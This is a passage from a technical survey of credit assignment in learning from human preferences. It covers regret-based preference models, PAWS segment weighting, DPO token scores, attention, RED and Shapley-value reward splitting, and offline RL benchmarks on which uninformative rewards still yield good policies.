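| Acrobot (swing up a two-part arm) | −87 ± 2 | −86 ± 1 |
| LunarLander | 151 ± 149 | 262 ± 7 |
| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | 1,627 ± 552 | 1,594 ± 451 |
| HalfCheetah | −39 ± 64 | 1,094 ± 179 |

On HalfCheetah, the agent learned to run with the finer labels but learned nothing without them. The pattern was the same with numerical scores (2 for whole trajectories, 1,123 for every step), so the difference came from the timing of the feedback. On three of the other tasks, the finer labels made no difference.

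An ordinary reward model, which sums step rewards, can use these labels too. Yu fitted one to the same comparisons and trained a policy on it. In a longer experiment on HalfCheetah, the policy scored 2,371, about the same as the 2,196 of Yu's method with a critic. On LunarLander it scored 205, compared with 258 for Yu's method. The sum could reproduce 99% of the comparisons on HalfCheetah but only about 70% on LunarLander, which probably explains the difference. Where a sum describes the judgements well, finer labels are enough to fix its credit problem.

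A program computed all these labels from the true reward and could always ignore what happened before time t, which a real judge might find difficult. In a small test, Yu had a language model rank attempts at landing on the left half of the pad, a requirement missing from the task's usual reward. In all five runs, nearly every attempt that didn't crash ended on the left, but only 27% of attempts landed properly, compared with 92% when the labels were perfect. Most early attempts are crashes, and the language model was barely better than chance at telling which of two similar crashes was worse. Nobody has yet tested the method with human judges, who would also have to judge what came later without being influenced by an early mistake.

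Asking for comparisons at more moments also can't recover what a win-or-lose label omits. Suppose one action always earns 0 points, while another earns 1 point nine times in ten and loses 20 points otherwise. The risky action loses 1.1 points on average but wins 90% of its comparisons with the safe one, so training moves towards it. More comparisons don't correct this, because none of them records how large the loss was.

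## The view that people judge decisions, and that updates should use whole segments

Most of the methods so far fit a reward for each step to people's choices between segments. Two related lines of work reject part of this procedure. The first is based on the view that raters judge the quality of the decisions in a segment, not the rewards it collects. The second trains the policy on whole segments because step values learned from them are unreliable.

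### Return and regret

To define the quality of a decision, let V\*(s) be the expected return from state s if every decision from then on is the best one available. Let Q\*(s, a) be the expected return if the program takes action a first and decides optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage of the action is

A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s).

It is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. The regret of a step is its advantage with the sign reversed, and the regret of a segment is the sum over its steps. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that the log-odds of preferring segment A to segment B equal regret(B) − regret(A). If actions have certain outcomes and there is no discounting, the values of the intermediate states cancel, which leaves

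regret = V\*(first state) − (return + V\*(last state)).

Suppose a robot loses 2 points when it hits the floor, earns 0 otherwise, and can get up again without losing more points. An upright robot then has a value of 0, and a robot that has tipped too far to recover has a value of −2. In clip A, an upright robot turns too sharply and tips too far to recover, but the clip ends before it lands. In clip B, a robot that has already tipped too far hits the floor.

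| | Value of first state | Return | Value of last state | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clip A (the turn) | 0 | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Clip B (the fall) | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |

The summed-reward model predicts that 88% of raters will prefer clip A, while the regret model predicts that 88% will prefer clip B. The regret model assigns all the blame to the turn because nothing the robot did afterwards could have made a difference.

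People may not choose the clip in which the robot hits the floor. Knox and colleagues give more persuasive examples. In one, an agent loses 1 point for each step it takes while trying to reach a goal. Two steps towards the goal and two steps away from it both have a return of −2, but the first pair has a regret of 0 and the second a regret of 4. In another, one car is speeding towards a brick wall but has not yet hit it, while a second car avoids a likely crash but gets scraped. The first car has the higher return, but most people would presumably prefer the second.

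The two models also treat luck differently. A segment in which someone buys a winning lottery ticket has a high return, but it also has positive regret because buying the ticket was still a poor decision. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either decisions or outcomes, and that training or the design of the rating interface can influence which they judge.

### What regret can identify

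Knox and colleagues prove that comparisons based on regret contain enough information to recover the best behaviour, because any reward function that fits the labels as well as possible has the same optimal policies as the true one. The theorem assumes unlimited labels that cover every possible pair of segments of some fixed length. It assumes that raters choose the segment with less regret more than half the time, and choose each equally often when the regrets are equal. It also assumes that the learner uses the regret model and can choose any reward function.

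In the proof, a segment has zero regret only if all its actions are optimal, so the segments at the top of the ranking show which actions are optimal in each state. This works even if raters never make errors, whereas the plain sum can fail in that case. For example, suppose a safe action earns 0, and a gamble wins 11 points or loses 10 with equal probability. The gamble is better on average, but would be worse if the prize were 9. A rater who always picks the higher return ranks the win first, the safe action second and the loss last in both cases. A rater who follows regret prefers the gamble if the prize is 11, even when it loses, and the safe action if the prize is 9.

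However, the theorem does not cover recovering the step rewards. Potential shaping changes the rewards but leaves every advantage the same, so regret-based labels can show which decision was bad but not whether the penalty in the true reward belongs at the turn or at the fall.

### What people chose in a delivery game

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited online workers to judge how a delivery van drove on a 10 × 10 grid. The van earned 50 points for reaching its destination and lost 50 for hitting a sheep. It lost 1 point for each step on ordinary road and 2 for each step on brick, while coins added 1 point and roadblocks subtracted 1. The workers learned these amounts as sums of money, practised driving the van, and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences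 from 50 people.

The regret model predicted these choices better, with an average cross-entropy loss of 0.57 on held-out data, against 0.62 for the summed-reward model and 0.69 for guessing. Very roughly, the regret model gave a probability of 57% to the choice a person made, and the summed-reward model gave 54%. Even the regret model leaves most of the variation unexplained.

The values of the first and last states affected people's preferences separately from the return. Among pairs whose returns differed by the same amount, people tended to favour the segment in which the van's position improved more (a rank correlation of at least 0.3). A model that counted the return and the last state but ignored the first never led to better policies than the regret model did.

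The difference mattered most when there were few comparisons. With about 18 to 90, learning with the regret model produced a near-optimal policy more often than learning with the summed-reward model. With about 180 or more, both models always produced one, although the regret model usually did slightly better. Knox and colleagues had collected some of the comparisons specifically to help the summed-reward model. Without those comparisons, the summed-reward model led to policies worse than acting at random.

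The participants had learned the exact rewards and had driven the van themselves, so they were well placed to see where a segment was heading. A contractor who sees an unfamiliar robot for 1.5 seconds may not be able to tell which action would have been best. Using V\* also takes extra computation, because it depends on the reward function and so changes every time training adjusts the reward. Knox and colleagues approximated V\* with a set of policies prepared in advance and a reward built from six features, which would be difficult in a complex task.

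### Mistaking an advantage for a reward

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers an explanation for why the summed-reward model works as well as it does if people respond to regret. The regret model and the summed-reward model both add up one number per step and put the difference between the totals into the same formula. So when the standard algorithm fits regret-based choices, it learns estimates of the advantage, which the next stage of training treats as rewards.

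This mistake is harmless if the estimates are perfect. The best action in every state earns 0 and every other action earns less, so always picking the action with the highest immediate reward is optimal. Using the advantage as a reward is equivalent to potential shaping with V\* as the potential, which moves the robot's penalty from the fall to the turn. In 100 small grid tasks, Q-learning, a standard algorithm, even learned faster from advantages estimated from 100,000 simulated comparisons than from the true reward.

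This can't fully explain why the plain sum works. In the 2017 experiments, training on a learned reward slightly outperformed training on the true reward even with a scripted teacher, which judged by returns rather than regret.

Imperfect estimates can cause trouble because, as with the plain sum, the labels don't determine the overall level of the estimates. If the best action in each state earns 0.1 instead of 0, for example, a robot can collect points forever by walking in circles. Knox and colleagues compared using the estimates as rewards with picking the action that has the highest estimate. They predicted that the direction of the error would depend on the best return available from a loop. The two methods performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the prediction was right in 73 of those.

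A partial remedy is to let training segments continue past the end of an episode, with a reward of 0 for each additional step. This gives the labels a fixed reference point and brings the best action's estimate closer to 0 without reaching it.

Knox and colleagues interpret the training of chat models in the same way. Developers fit a score to each reply and then train the model as if the conversation ended there. This is hard to justify if the score is a reward, because a reply also affects the rest of the conversation, but an advantage already includes those later effects.

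### Learning a policy without a reward model

*Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) uses the regret model to train a policy directly. It uses a version of reinforcement learning that also rewards the policy for varying its actions. In this version, the advantage of an action equals α log π\*(a | s), where π\* is the optimal policy and α sets the weight of the reward for variety. The policy's log-probabilities can therefore replace the advantages in the preference formula, so training needs no reward model or value function.

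For example, with α = 1 and no discounting, suppose the policy gives a probability of 0.5 to each of the two actions in clip A, and probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1 to those in clip B. The products for the two clips are 0.25 and 0.05, so the predicted probability of choosing A is 0.25 / 0.30, or about 0.83. Training adjusts the policy until such predictions match the labels.

Probabilities must add up to 1 in every state, so the overall level is no longer arbitrary. But the division of credit among steps is still arbitrary, since lowering the probability of one action and raising that of another can leave the product the same. Hejna and colleagues show that with limited data, many policies can have the same loss, including some that favour actions absent from the data. They add a term that keeps the policy closer to the recorded actions.

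With simulated regret-based labels and many comparisons per segment, the method beat a two-stage method on five of six robot-arm tasks. It also trained 1.6 times as fast when learning from images. Results were mixed on the human labels from Kim and colleagues. It scored 109 to Preference Transformer's 87 on one hopper dataset, but 48 to 77 on one walker dataset. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the person who labelled the walker data followed planned rules that don't fit the regret model.

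In *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025) also score a trajectory by the product of its action probabilities. Their method also accepts comparisons between two actions in the same state, which make clear which step the label refers to.

### Weighting whole segments

Taranovic and colleagues think the mismatch between labels on totals and training on step values is a bigger problem than the lack of detailed labels. Their method, PAWS, therefore uses only totals in both stages.

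The first stage is conventional. A network gives each state and action an advantage, and training fits the sums to the labels with the standard loss. In the second stage, each recorded segment τ receives the weight

w(τ) = exp(A(τ) / λ),

where A(τ) is its total advantage and λ controls how strongly the weights favour the best segments. This formula comes from an optimization problem: raise the average advantage as far as possible while staying within a set distance of the recorded data. The policy then learns to imitate the recordings by maximizing

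Σ w(τ) × [log π(a₁ | s₁) + … + log π(a_N | s_N)],

where the sum runs over all segments and N is the number of steps in each. Every action in a segment has the same weight.

If three segments have total advantages of 0, −1 and −3, and λ is 1, their weights are 1, 0.37 and 0.05, so the first accounts for about 71% of the training signal. PAWS sets λ through the effective sample size, (Σw)² / Σw², which here means the policy learns from about 1.8 segments' worth of data. Taranovic and colleagues fixed the effective sample size at 10% of the data for robot-arm tasks and 30% for locomotion.

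They tested PAWS on ten robot-arm tasks, with 64-step segments from four policies that ranged from poor to expert. A scripted teacher preferred the segment whose actions were more probable under the best policy. The table gives average success rates in per cent. Both versions of PAWS in the table use a transformer as the advantage network.

| Method | 50 labels | 500 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating the recordings without weights | 46.2 | 57.3 |
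| Contrastive Preference Learning | 42.9 | 67.6 |
| Preference Transformer | 50.1 | 73.5 |
| PAWS with a separate weight for each step | 44 | 63 |
| PAWS | 51.6 | 78.2 |

Switching from step weights to segment weights raised success by 15 points with 500 labels, and by 11 points with a simpler network. With an advantage network trained on 64-step segments, success fell from 78% to 76%, 70% and 64% when the policy update used segments of 32, 16 and 8 steps.

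This comparison probably overstates the harm from step values. Preference Transformer also trains its policy on single-step rewards, yet it did much better than PAWS with step weights. Preference Transformer has a value function that carries credit back to earlier steps, while both versions of PAWS only imitate. PAWS beat the best method that uses step values by about 5 points with 500 labels and by less than 2 with 50.

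On each of four locomotion tasks, one of the two PAWS networks had the highest average return, but neither was best on all four. Taranovic and colleagues also collected labels from ten people, each of whom compared 50 pairs per task. PAWS with the simpler network opened a door in 86% of attempts, compared with 77% for Preference Transformer. For pressing a button, the best PAWS result was 57% and Preference Transformer's was 55%, a difference well within the margin of error.

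To measure credit assignment more directly, the researchers compared how the trained policy and the expert ranked the actions within a segment by probability. The average rank correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.22 with segment weights and 0.05 with step weights. Even 0.22 is low, and for sweeping an object into a target the correlation with segment weights was 0.00, although PAWS succeeded at that task 74% of the time. The test compares finished policies, so it doesn't show how accurate the advantages were.

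### Does an equal weight avoid credit assignment?

Within a segment, PAWS does avoid relying on a division that the label leaves open. Suppose a segment contains a good stride, a sharp turn and a fall, and its total advantage is −2. Two advantage networks divide this total differently (again with λ = 1):

| Advantages of stride, turn and fall | Segment weights | Step weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0, −2, 0 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 | 1, 0.14, 1 |
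| −0.67, −0.67, −0.67 | 0.14, 0.14, 0.14 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.51 |

The segment weights are the same in both rows. Step weights give the policy a clear signal against the turn in the first row and none in the second.

But the good stride also has a weight of only 0.14, so PAWS averages over the segment's steps. Like the plain sum, it has to separate good actions from bad ones by comparing segments. Suppose that in some state, half the recordings contain a sharp turn and half a gentle one. If the segments with sharp turns have an average weight of 0.2 and those with gentle turns 0.8, the policy will learn to turn gently 80% of the time. This works well if the segments are otherwise similar. If skilled policies have a useless habit, such as a wide swing of the arm, PAWS will copy the habit along with the skill.

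The experiments suited this kind of averaging because each segment came from a single policy and was therefore fairly even in quality. A segment's total mostly has to indicate which policy produced it, which is easier with a longer segment. Taranovic and colleagues acknowledge that equal weights work less well when a segment mixes good and bad actions. A rejected clip of 19 good strides and one bad turn is an example. The researchers expect step weights to do better when random noise makes quality vary from one action to the next.

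### Token rewards in language models

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It compares the model π with a frozen earlier version, π_ref, and scores each token by

β log [ π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) ],

where β is a constant. If β is 0.1, a token whose probability has doubled scores about 0.07, and one whose probability has halved scores about −0.07. These scores add up to a score for the answer, and the difference between the two answers' scores goes into the usual preference formula.

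The original derivation of DPO treated a whole answer as one action. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive it for single tokens and prove that, for an optimal model, the score of a token equals

r(s, a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s),

where s is the text so far and s′ is the text with the new token added. This is an advantage, measured relative to the frozen model. If a wrong number early in an answer makes a good ending impossible, V\* drops at that number and the token gets the penalty at once, even if the rater notices the mistake only at the end.

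Rafailov and colleagues conclude that DPO can perform a kind of credit assignment, and they prove that it can represent any token reward up to potential shaping. But the equation describes a model that has already reached the optimum. During training, the label constrains only the answers' total scores, and the loss pushes up the log-probability of every token in the preferred answer with equal weight. Experiments are needed to show whether useful token scores emerge in practice.

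Even DPO's totals are less reliable than an ordinary reward model's. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compared the two kinds of score using language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and found that DPO's consistently did worse. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) traces the weakness to a reliance on superficial features of the tokens. Making particular words more probable does not necessarily raise the score of an answer that expresses the same idea in different words.

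There is less evidence on single tokens. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) plots token scores for one pair of answers and concludes that DPO's scores are imprecise. A modified version of DPO separated preferred from rejected answers by a wider average margin on held-out data (0.74 against 0.54), but that margin compares total scores for whole answers. *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (2025) gives more encouraging results for a related score. When a prompt described a user's preferences, such as a liking for mornings, the model's probabilities changed mainly at the relevant words. But because the prompt stated the preference, the model did not have to work out from comparisons which words mattered.

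Zhao, Wang and Wu (*Se-DPO*, 2026) tracked DPO's token scores during training and found that the highest-scoring tokens kept changing. They attribute earlier findings of high scores on punctuation and line breaks to measuring too early. Their main evidence is that the ranking of tokens becomes more similar to the final ranking as training proceeds. But any final ranking has a similarity of 1 to itself, so this doesn't show that the final scores fall on meaningful words.

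Their own method gives more weight to tokens with large scores, after allowing for how uncertain the frozen model was at each position. It updates these token weights throughout training, and only about a third of the tokens in the top fifth by weight early on were still there at the end. In one setting, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 40.8% with DPO to 50.6%, while keeping the token weights fixed gave 41.2%. On another benchmark, MT-Bench, the same model's score fell from 8.2 to 6.9.

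## The view that a finished reward model's score can be split over a text

DPO's token scores come from the policy itself. Other methods use the usual separate reward model to score a finished answer, then divide that score among the tokens. They need no new labels and don't change the reward model. They differ mainly in how they calculate each token's share.

### Why the score arrives at the end

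Reward models for text usually score only the whole answer, whereas Christiano and colleagues' reward model scored every step. Raters compare whole answers, and the merit of an answer is rarely the sum of the merits of its tokens. For example, the word "not" can improve or ruin a film review, depending on the next word.

The usual algorithm for the second stage, proximal policy optimization (PPO), treats each token as an action and expects a reward after each one. As Chan, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard arrangement, the last token receives the whole score and every other token receives 0. In an answer of 200 tokens, the first 199 earn nothing. (Developers often add a small penalty at every token for straying from the original model, but this says nothing about how to raise the score.)

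The value function can in principle carry the score back to earlier tokens, as it did with the robot's fall, but it learns slowly from rewards that come only at the end, and its early estimates are noisy.

### Three ways to divide a score

Chan and colleagues' method, Attention Based Credit, uses the attention weights in the reward model's last layer, taken at the final token, where the model computes its score. The method averages them over the layer's parallel attention heads and rescales them to add up to 1 over the answer. If αₜ is the weight on token t and r(x, y) is the score of answer y to prompt x, the token earns

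β × αₜ × r(x, y),

and the last token also receives (1 − β) × r(x, y). The constant β sets how much of the score to split, and at β = 1 the method splits all of it. The extra cost is close to zero, because the reward model computes the attention weights anyway.

As in Hindsight PRIOR, the weights are never negative, so every token's reward has the same sign as the score. The sign matters less than it seems, since comparisons don't determine where zero lies and PPO compares rewards with the value function's predictions. The bigger problem is that two phrases with the same weight earn the same reward, even if one raised the score and the other lowered it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but suggest that answers with both good and bad parts will tend to have scores near 0, which would keep the misassigned rewards small.

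Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, instead score the answer as it grows. A token's reward is the change in the score when the token appears:

r(x, y₁…yₜ) − r(x, y₁…yₜ₋₁).

This also takes little extra compute, because the reward model already has an internal state for every token and RED only has to apply the small final layer to each state. Rewards can now be negative. In an example from the paper, a user asks whether Walt Disney created Mickey Mouse, and the opening "Yes" receives the largest share of the score.

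A weakness of RED is that the labels constrain only the scores of finished answers, so the score of half a sentence is a by-product of training. Early and colleagues' embedding LSTM, which used the same kind of subtraction, had this problem too.

The third method is *SCAR* (Cao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which uses Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint profit among the people who earned it. The "players" here are units of text, such as tokens, phrases or sentences. Imagine starting with a blank answer and adding its units in some order. Each unit changes the score when it arrives, and its Shapley value is the average change over all possible orders:

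φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

The sum runs over every set S of other units, N is the number of units, and v(S) is the reward model's score when only the units in S are visible. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the units in S come before unit i. SCAR replaces the hidden units with blank spaces and sets the value of an empty answer to 0.

Shapley values always add up to the full score. Units that contribute equally receive equal shares, a unit that never changes the score receives 0, and if the score is a sum of two other scores, each share is the sum of the corresponding shares. No other rule has all four properties.

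To compare the methods, suppose a reward model scores the prompt alone at 0 and gives these scores to short film reviews: −1 for "not", −3 for "bad", 3 for "good", 2 for "not bad" and −2 for "not good". Adding "bad" first lowers the score from 0 to −3, and adding it after "not" raises the score from −1 to 2. These changes average 0, so "not" gets both of the points for "not bad". The table also assumes attention weights of 0.3 and 0.7.

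| Split | "not" in "not bad" | "bad" | "not" in "not good" | "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at the end | 0 | 2 | 0 | −2 |
| Even | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Attention | 0.6 | 1.4 | −0.6 | −1.4 |
| RED | −1 | 3 | −1 | −1 |
| Shapley values | 2 | 0 | −3 | 1 |

Every row adds up to 2 for the first review and −2 for the second.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because the reward model has to score every subset of the units, and an answer of 20 tokens has about a million subsets. SCAR reduces the computation by using larger units for longer texts and by approximating the Shapley value with the Owen value, a related quantity that sorts the units into nested groups. To compute one unit's share, the method breaks up only that unit's own group and includes or leaves out every other group as a whole. The number of scores needed then grows with the square of the number of units. In a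 summarization task, 1,000 training steps took 48 GPU hours with tokens as units and 7 with phrases. The learning curves were similar, although Cao and colleagues ran each version only once.

Zhang (2025), in *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications*, criticizes earlier methods because they score partial answers, which differ from the finished answers that the reward model was trained on. But SCAR, which Zhang helped to develop, has a similar problem, since it scores answers full of blanks, which the reward model was probably never trained on. Cao and colleagues list this among SCAR's limitations.

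One film review shows how Shapley values differ from attention. The review, which scores 10, calls some early scenes "disturbing to sit through" and then praises a "deeply powerful and moving story". Attention puts much of the credit on the final full stop and almost none on the important early words. The Shapley values give 4.0 points to "moving" and 2.2 to "powerful", and subtract about 3 points for the complaint about the early scenes.

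### Why the best policy stays the same

All three papers argue that splitting the score doesn't change which policy is best. Chan and colleagues base their proof on potential shaping. Their potential is the part of the score paid out so far,

Φ = r(x, y) × (α₁ + … + αₜ),

so each token's reward is the increase in the potential. But the theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell requires a potential that depends only on the current state, which here is the text so far. This one contains the final score and the final attention weights, and both depend on text that the model has not yet written. In the example, the potential after "not" is 0.6 if the next word is "bad" and −0.6 if it is "good", so no single number belongs to that state. Chan and colleagues treat the rest of the answer as fixed by the current policy. This gives the state a single number, but one that changes whenever the policy does,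 and the theorem doesn't allow for that either.

Their conclusion holds for a simpler reason. Without discounting, an answer's return is the sum of its token rewards. The attention weights add up to 1, so this sum equals the score. Every finished answer therefore has the same return as it did before the score was split, and every policy has the same average return. Cao and colleagues prove their own result this way, although they also describe it as potential shaping. The argument even covers β = 1, the setting that worked best on film reviews and that Chan and colleagues thought their proof did not cover. The argument fails with discounting, because moving a reward earlier then gives it more weight in the return.

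RED has a proper potential, because the score of the text so far depends only on that text. Its token rewards add up to the score of the answer minus the score of the prompt alone. The prompt's score is the same for every answer to that prompt, so it doesn't affect which answer is best.

The guarantee is useful, but it is not evidence that a split is correct. It holds for any set of weights that adds up to 1, including random weights and weights that give the whole score to the third word.

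### Credit for words already written

The guarantee also covers only the total reward for a whole answer, while developers normally use PPO to evaluate each choice of token by the rewards from that token onwards. This is usually right, because a choice can't change rewards already received. But when attention or Shapley values are used to split the score, each new token affects the rewards of earlier ones.

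Suppose the model in the example has written "not" and must choose the next word. "Bad" leads to a score of 2 and "good" to −2. Shapley values give 0 to "bad" and 1 to "good", and the rest of each score goes to "not". An algorithm that counts only the rewards after "not" would therefore learn to write "not good". SCAR keeps a fifth of the score at the end in two of its three tasks, which would make the two words tie in this example. RED gives 3 to "bad" and −1 to "good", a difference of 4, which matches the difference between the scores.

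An even split leads to the right decision in this choice but can distort decisions about length. Suppose the model has written nine words and can either stop after a tenth or continue to 20, and both answers score 5. The rewards from the tenth word on add up to 0.5 for the short answer and 2.75 for the long one. The long answer would still look better if it scored only 4. The value function cannot correct this, because it also predicts only later rewards. It is unclear how often such distortions matter in practice, but they can occur even when the totals are equal.

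RED avoids the problem, but Li and colleagues prove that every token has the same advantage under RED as when the whole score comes at the end. With a perfect value function, RED would therefore make no difference to training. Any benefit has to come from making the value function easier to learn. With RED, the value function has to predict only how much the score will change during the rest of the answer, which may well be easier than predicting the final score.

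### Comparisons with an even split

An even split is a good control because it gives every token a reward but contains no information about which tokens mattered. Chan and colleagues compared it with a split based on attention on three tasks. GPT-2, a small model, wrote film reviews, and a classifier of positive and negative reviews scored them. Larger models summarized Reddit posts and answered users' requests, and reward models trained on human comparisons scored the results. Cao and colleagues used similar tasks and took their code for the film reviews and dialogue from Chan and colleagues.

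The table shows average scores from the reward models. The two sets of summarization scores use different models and are not comparable.

| Experiment | All at the end | Even | Attention | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues, film reviews | 7.21 | 6.60 | 8.32 | |
| Chan and colleagues, summaries | 9.03 | 9.03 | 9.18 | |
| Chan and colleagues, dialogue | 5.78 | 6.44 | 6.55 | |
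| Cao and colleagues, film reviews | 6.86 | 7.73 | 8.48 | 9.27 |
| Cao and colleagues, summaries | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.85 | 4.35 |
| Cao and colleagues, dialogue | 6.93 | 6.17 | 6.59 | 7.31 |

In Chan and colleagues' dialogue task, splitting the reward by attention improved the score by 0.77, and splitting it evenly improved it by 0.66. Most of the gain therefore came from giving every token some reward rather than from choosing the right tokens. An AI judge preferred the attention-trained model's answers to those of the model trained on the end score in 69% of comparisons, but it did not compare them with the even-split model's answers. On summaries, the differences are within the margin of error.

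The film reviews are better evidence for attention. Splitting the score evenly did worse there than leaving it at the end, while splitting it by the reward model's attention matched the best result of the end-score policy in less than half as many steps. Chan and colleagues also tried the attention weights of the model that writes the text, but these did only slightly better than an even split. So the reward model's attention seems to have contained useful information about where to put the credit.

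They then forced the reviews to be longer, from 20–30 tokens up to 140–160. Training on the end score became increasingly unstable, and more runs collapsed after a good start. Every method that spread the score remained stable, including the even split. They had not tuned the settings for each method, so some of the failed runs might have succeeded with better settings.

In Cao and colleagues' dialogue task, by contrast, spreading the score evenly gave a worse result than the end score, at 6.17 compared with 6.93. Zhang, who lists the same results, gives 6.59 for attention, which is also below the end score. The reversal may be because Chan and colleagues averaged the score over the whole of training, which favours methods that learn quickly, while Cao and colleagues tested the finished policies on new prompts. An even split could speed up early learning and still lead to a worse policy.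 The order of the even split and the end score also reverses for film reviews, in the opposite direction, but there the end-score results varied by 0.86 between runs, about as much as the difference between the two methods.

Attention beat the even split in all six experiments, though sometimes by very little. Shapley values had the highest average wherever Cao and colleagues tested them. AI judges preferred SCAR's summaries to those from attention in 60% of comparisons, and its dialogue answers in 55%. For film reviews, SCAR led attention by 0.79, but the attention results varied by 1.60 between runs, so the lead is not conclusive.

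Li and colleagues tested RED on question answering with two versions of Meta's LLaMA model. The first scored 1.46 with the end score, −0.43 with attention and 3.48 with RED. The second scored 3.97, 2.48 and 5.63. On summaries, the gains from RED were small for both (0.218 to 0.222 and 1.88 to 1.99). Attention also gives a reward to every token, so its poor results suggest that spreading the score isn't enough and that a bad split can do harm. The experiments didn't test an even split, so they don't show how much of RED's gain came from how it divided the score among tokens.

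Another test suggests that the split doesn't need to be very accurate. Li and colleagues added random noise to each token's reward and adjusted the last reward to keep the total the same. RED did better than the end score even when the noise was as large as the normal variation between rewards within an answer. But the noisy rewards still contained the original ones, so this is a weaker test than one with a purely random split.

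All these scores come from the reward model that trained the policy, so a method that raises them faster may also exploit the reward model's mistakes faster. Chan and colleagues saw no sign that attention made such exploitation worse, but they did not study it in detail.

### Larger units and cheaper estimates

Later papers differ on how finely to split the score. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) argues that when labels are noisy and cover only whole answers, rewards for single tokens can amplify the noise. Its method first divides the score among sentences. It replaces each sentence with several alternatives, records how the score and the sentence's meaning change, and uses these changes to set the sentence's share. A small network then divides each share among the tokens. The paper reports more stable training with competitive quality. But all the shares are positive, so no sentence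 can earn a penalty in an answer with a positive score. Splitting the score by attention has the same limitation, which SCAR had removed.

Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *ShapE-GRPO*, split the score over even larger units, whole suggestions. Their model writes a list of suggestions, and the list's score is the score of its best suggestion. Ordinary training gives that full score to every suggestion, so bad ones benefit from appearing next to a good one. Shapley values correct this, and a formula computes them quickly and exactly for this kind of score. If three suggestions are worth 5, 4 and 3 points, all three share the first 3 points, the best two share the next point, and the best one keeps the last, which gives shares of 2.5, 1.5 and 1. Ai and colleagues argue that suggestions are a more natural unit for Shapley values than tokens, because the order of suggestions doesn't affect the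 score, whereas the order of words in a sentence does.

In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) try to compute token rewards more efficiently. They define a token's influence as the change in the score when a padding token replaces it. Measuring this directly takes one run of the reward model per token, so they estimate all the changes at once from the gradient, which describes how the score responds to small changes in the numbers that represent each token. This takes one forward and one backward pass, but the estimate may be poor because replacing a whole token is not a small change.

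Their method, P2T, applies this to a reward model that scores each stage of a solution to a maths problem. If a stage scores R and a token has a share w of the total influence, ignoring signs, the token receives R + 0.5 × w × R. In a stage with a score of −0.6, a token with no influence receives −0.6 and one with 40% of the influence receives −0.72. The most influential token in a bad stage therefore gets the largest penalty, even if it raised the score. Wu and colleagues tried a version that used the signs, and it did worse. They suggest that the positive and negative parts were out of balance. This is some evidence that negative credit is not always an advantage.

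P2T gives every token the full stage score plus its share, which changes the total, so the argument from equal returns doesn't apply. A 7-billion-parameter model trained with P2T averaged 53.8% across seven maths benchmarks, compared with 48.0% when trained on the correctness of the final answer alone. But P2T also adds the stage scores, which contain new information, so this comparison doesn't show how much the division among tokens helped.

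Several other methods from 2026 keep an answer's total credit fixed and change only how it is divided among the tokens. *ARCA* (2026) derives its weights from the policy's own computations. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, and equal weights serve as the baseline. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (2026) handles answers that have several scores for different qualities. It gives each score its own weights over the tokens, and uses the same weights whether an answer did better or worse than average. *TIDE* (2026) reverses part of its rule when an answer is bad. It gives extra credit in a good answer to tokens where the model departed from its usual behaviour, but puts the blame in a bad answer on tokens where the model kept to it, so as not to discourage exploration. *TIDE* and *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* both preserve the total, but they can assign the blame for the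 same failure to different tokens.

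## Does better credit explain better policies?

Researchers usually defend a way of assigning credit by training a policy with it and reporting the policy's score. But the score is evidence about the reward model only if a worse reward would have led to a worse policy. Two studies in 2023 found that this was often not true on popular benchmarks.

### Good policies from wrong rewards

Both studies concern offline reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm trains the policy on a fixed collection of recordings and can't try anything out for itself. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, took 17 datasets from D4RL, a widely used public collection. They replaced every reward with zero, or with the average reward of the dataset, so that the rewards no longer indicated which actions were good. Here are the scores on four of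 the datasets:

| Recordings | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, from a partly trained policy | 1,152 | 1,193 | 964 | 18 |
| HalfCheetah, from a partly trained policy | 4,096 | 3,984 | 3,898 | −286 |
| Small maze | 104 | 57 | 55 | 50 |
| Medium maze | 135 | 31 | 35 | 45 |

The hopper did slightly better with a constant reward than with the true one. In the mazes, where the recordings show a ball travelling between random points, policies trained with uninformative rewards did little or no better than acting at random. Shin and colleagues therefore evaluated reward learning mainly on the five datasets where uninformative rewards clearly worsened performance.

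A weak algorithm may explain part of this result. The algorithm behind these scores copies the recordings when all rewards are zero. With the true reward, it scored only 468 on expert recordings of HalfCheetah, but 4,096 on mediocre ones. An algorithm that makes such poor use of good data could easily hide the harm done by a bad reward.

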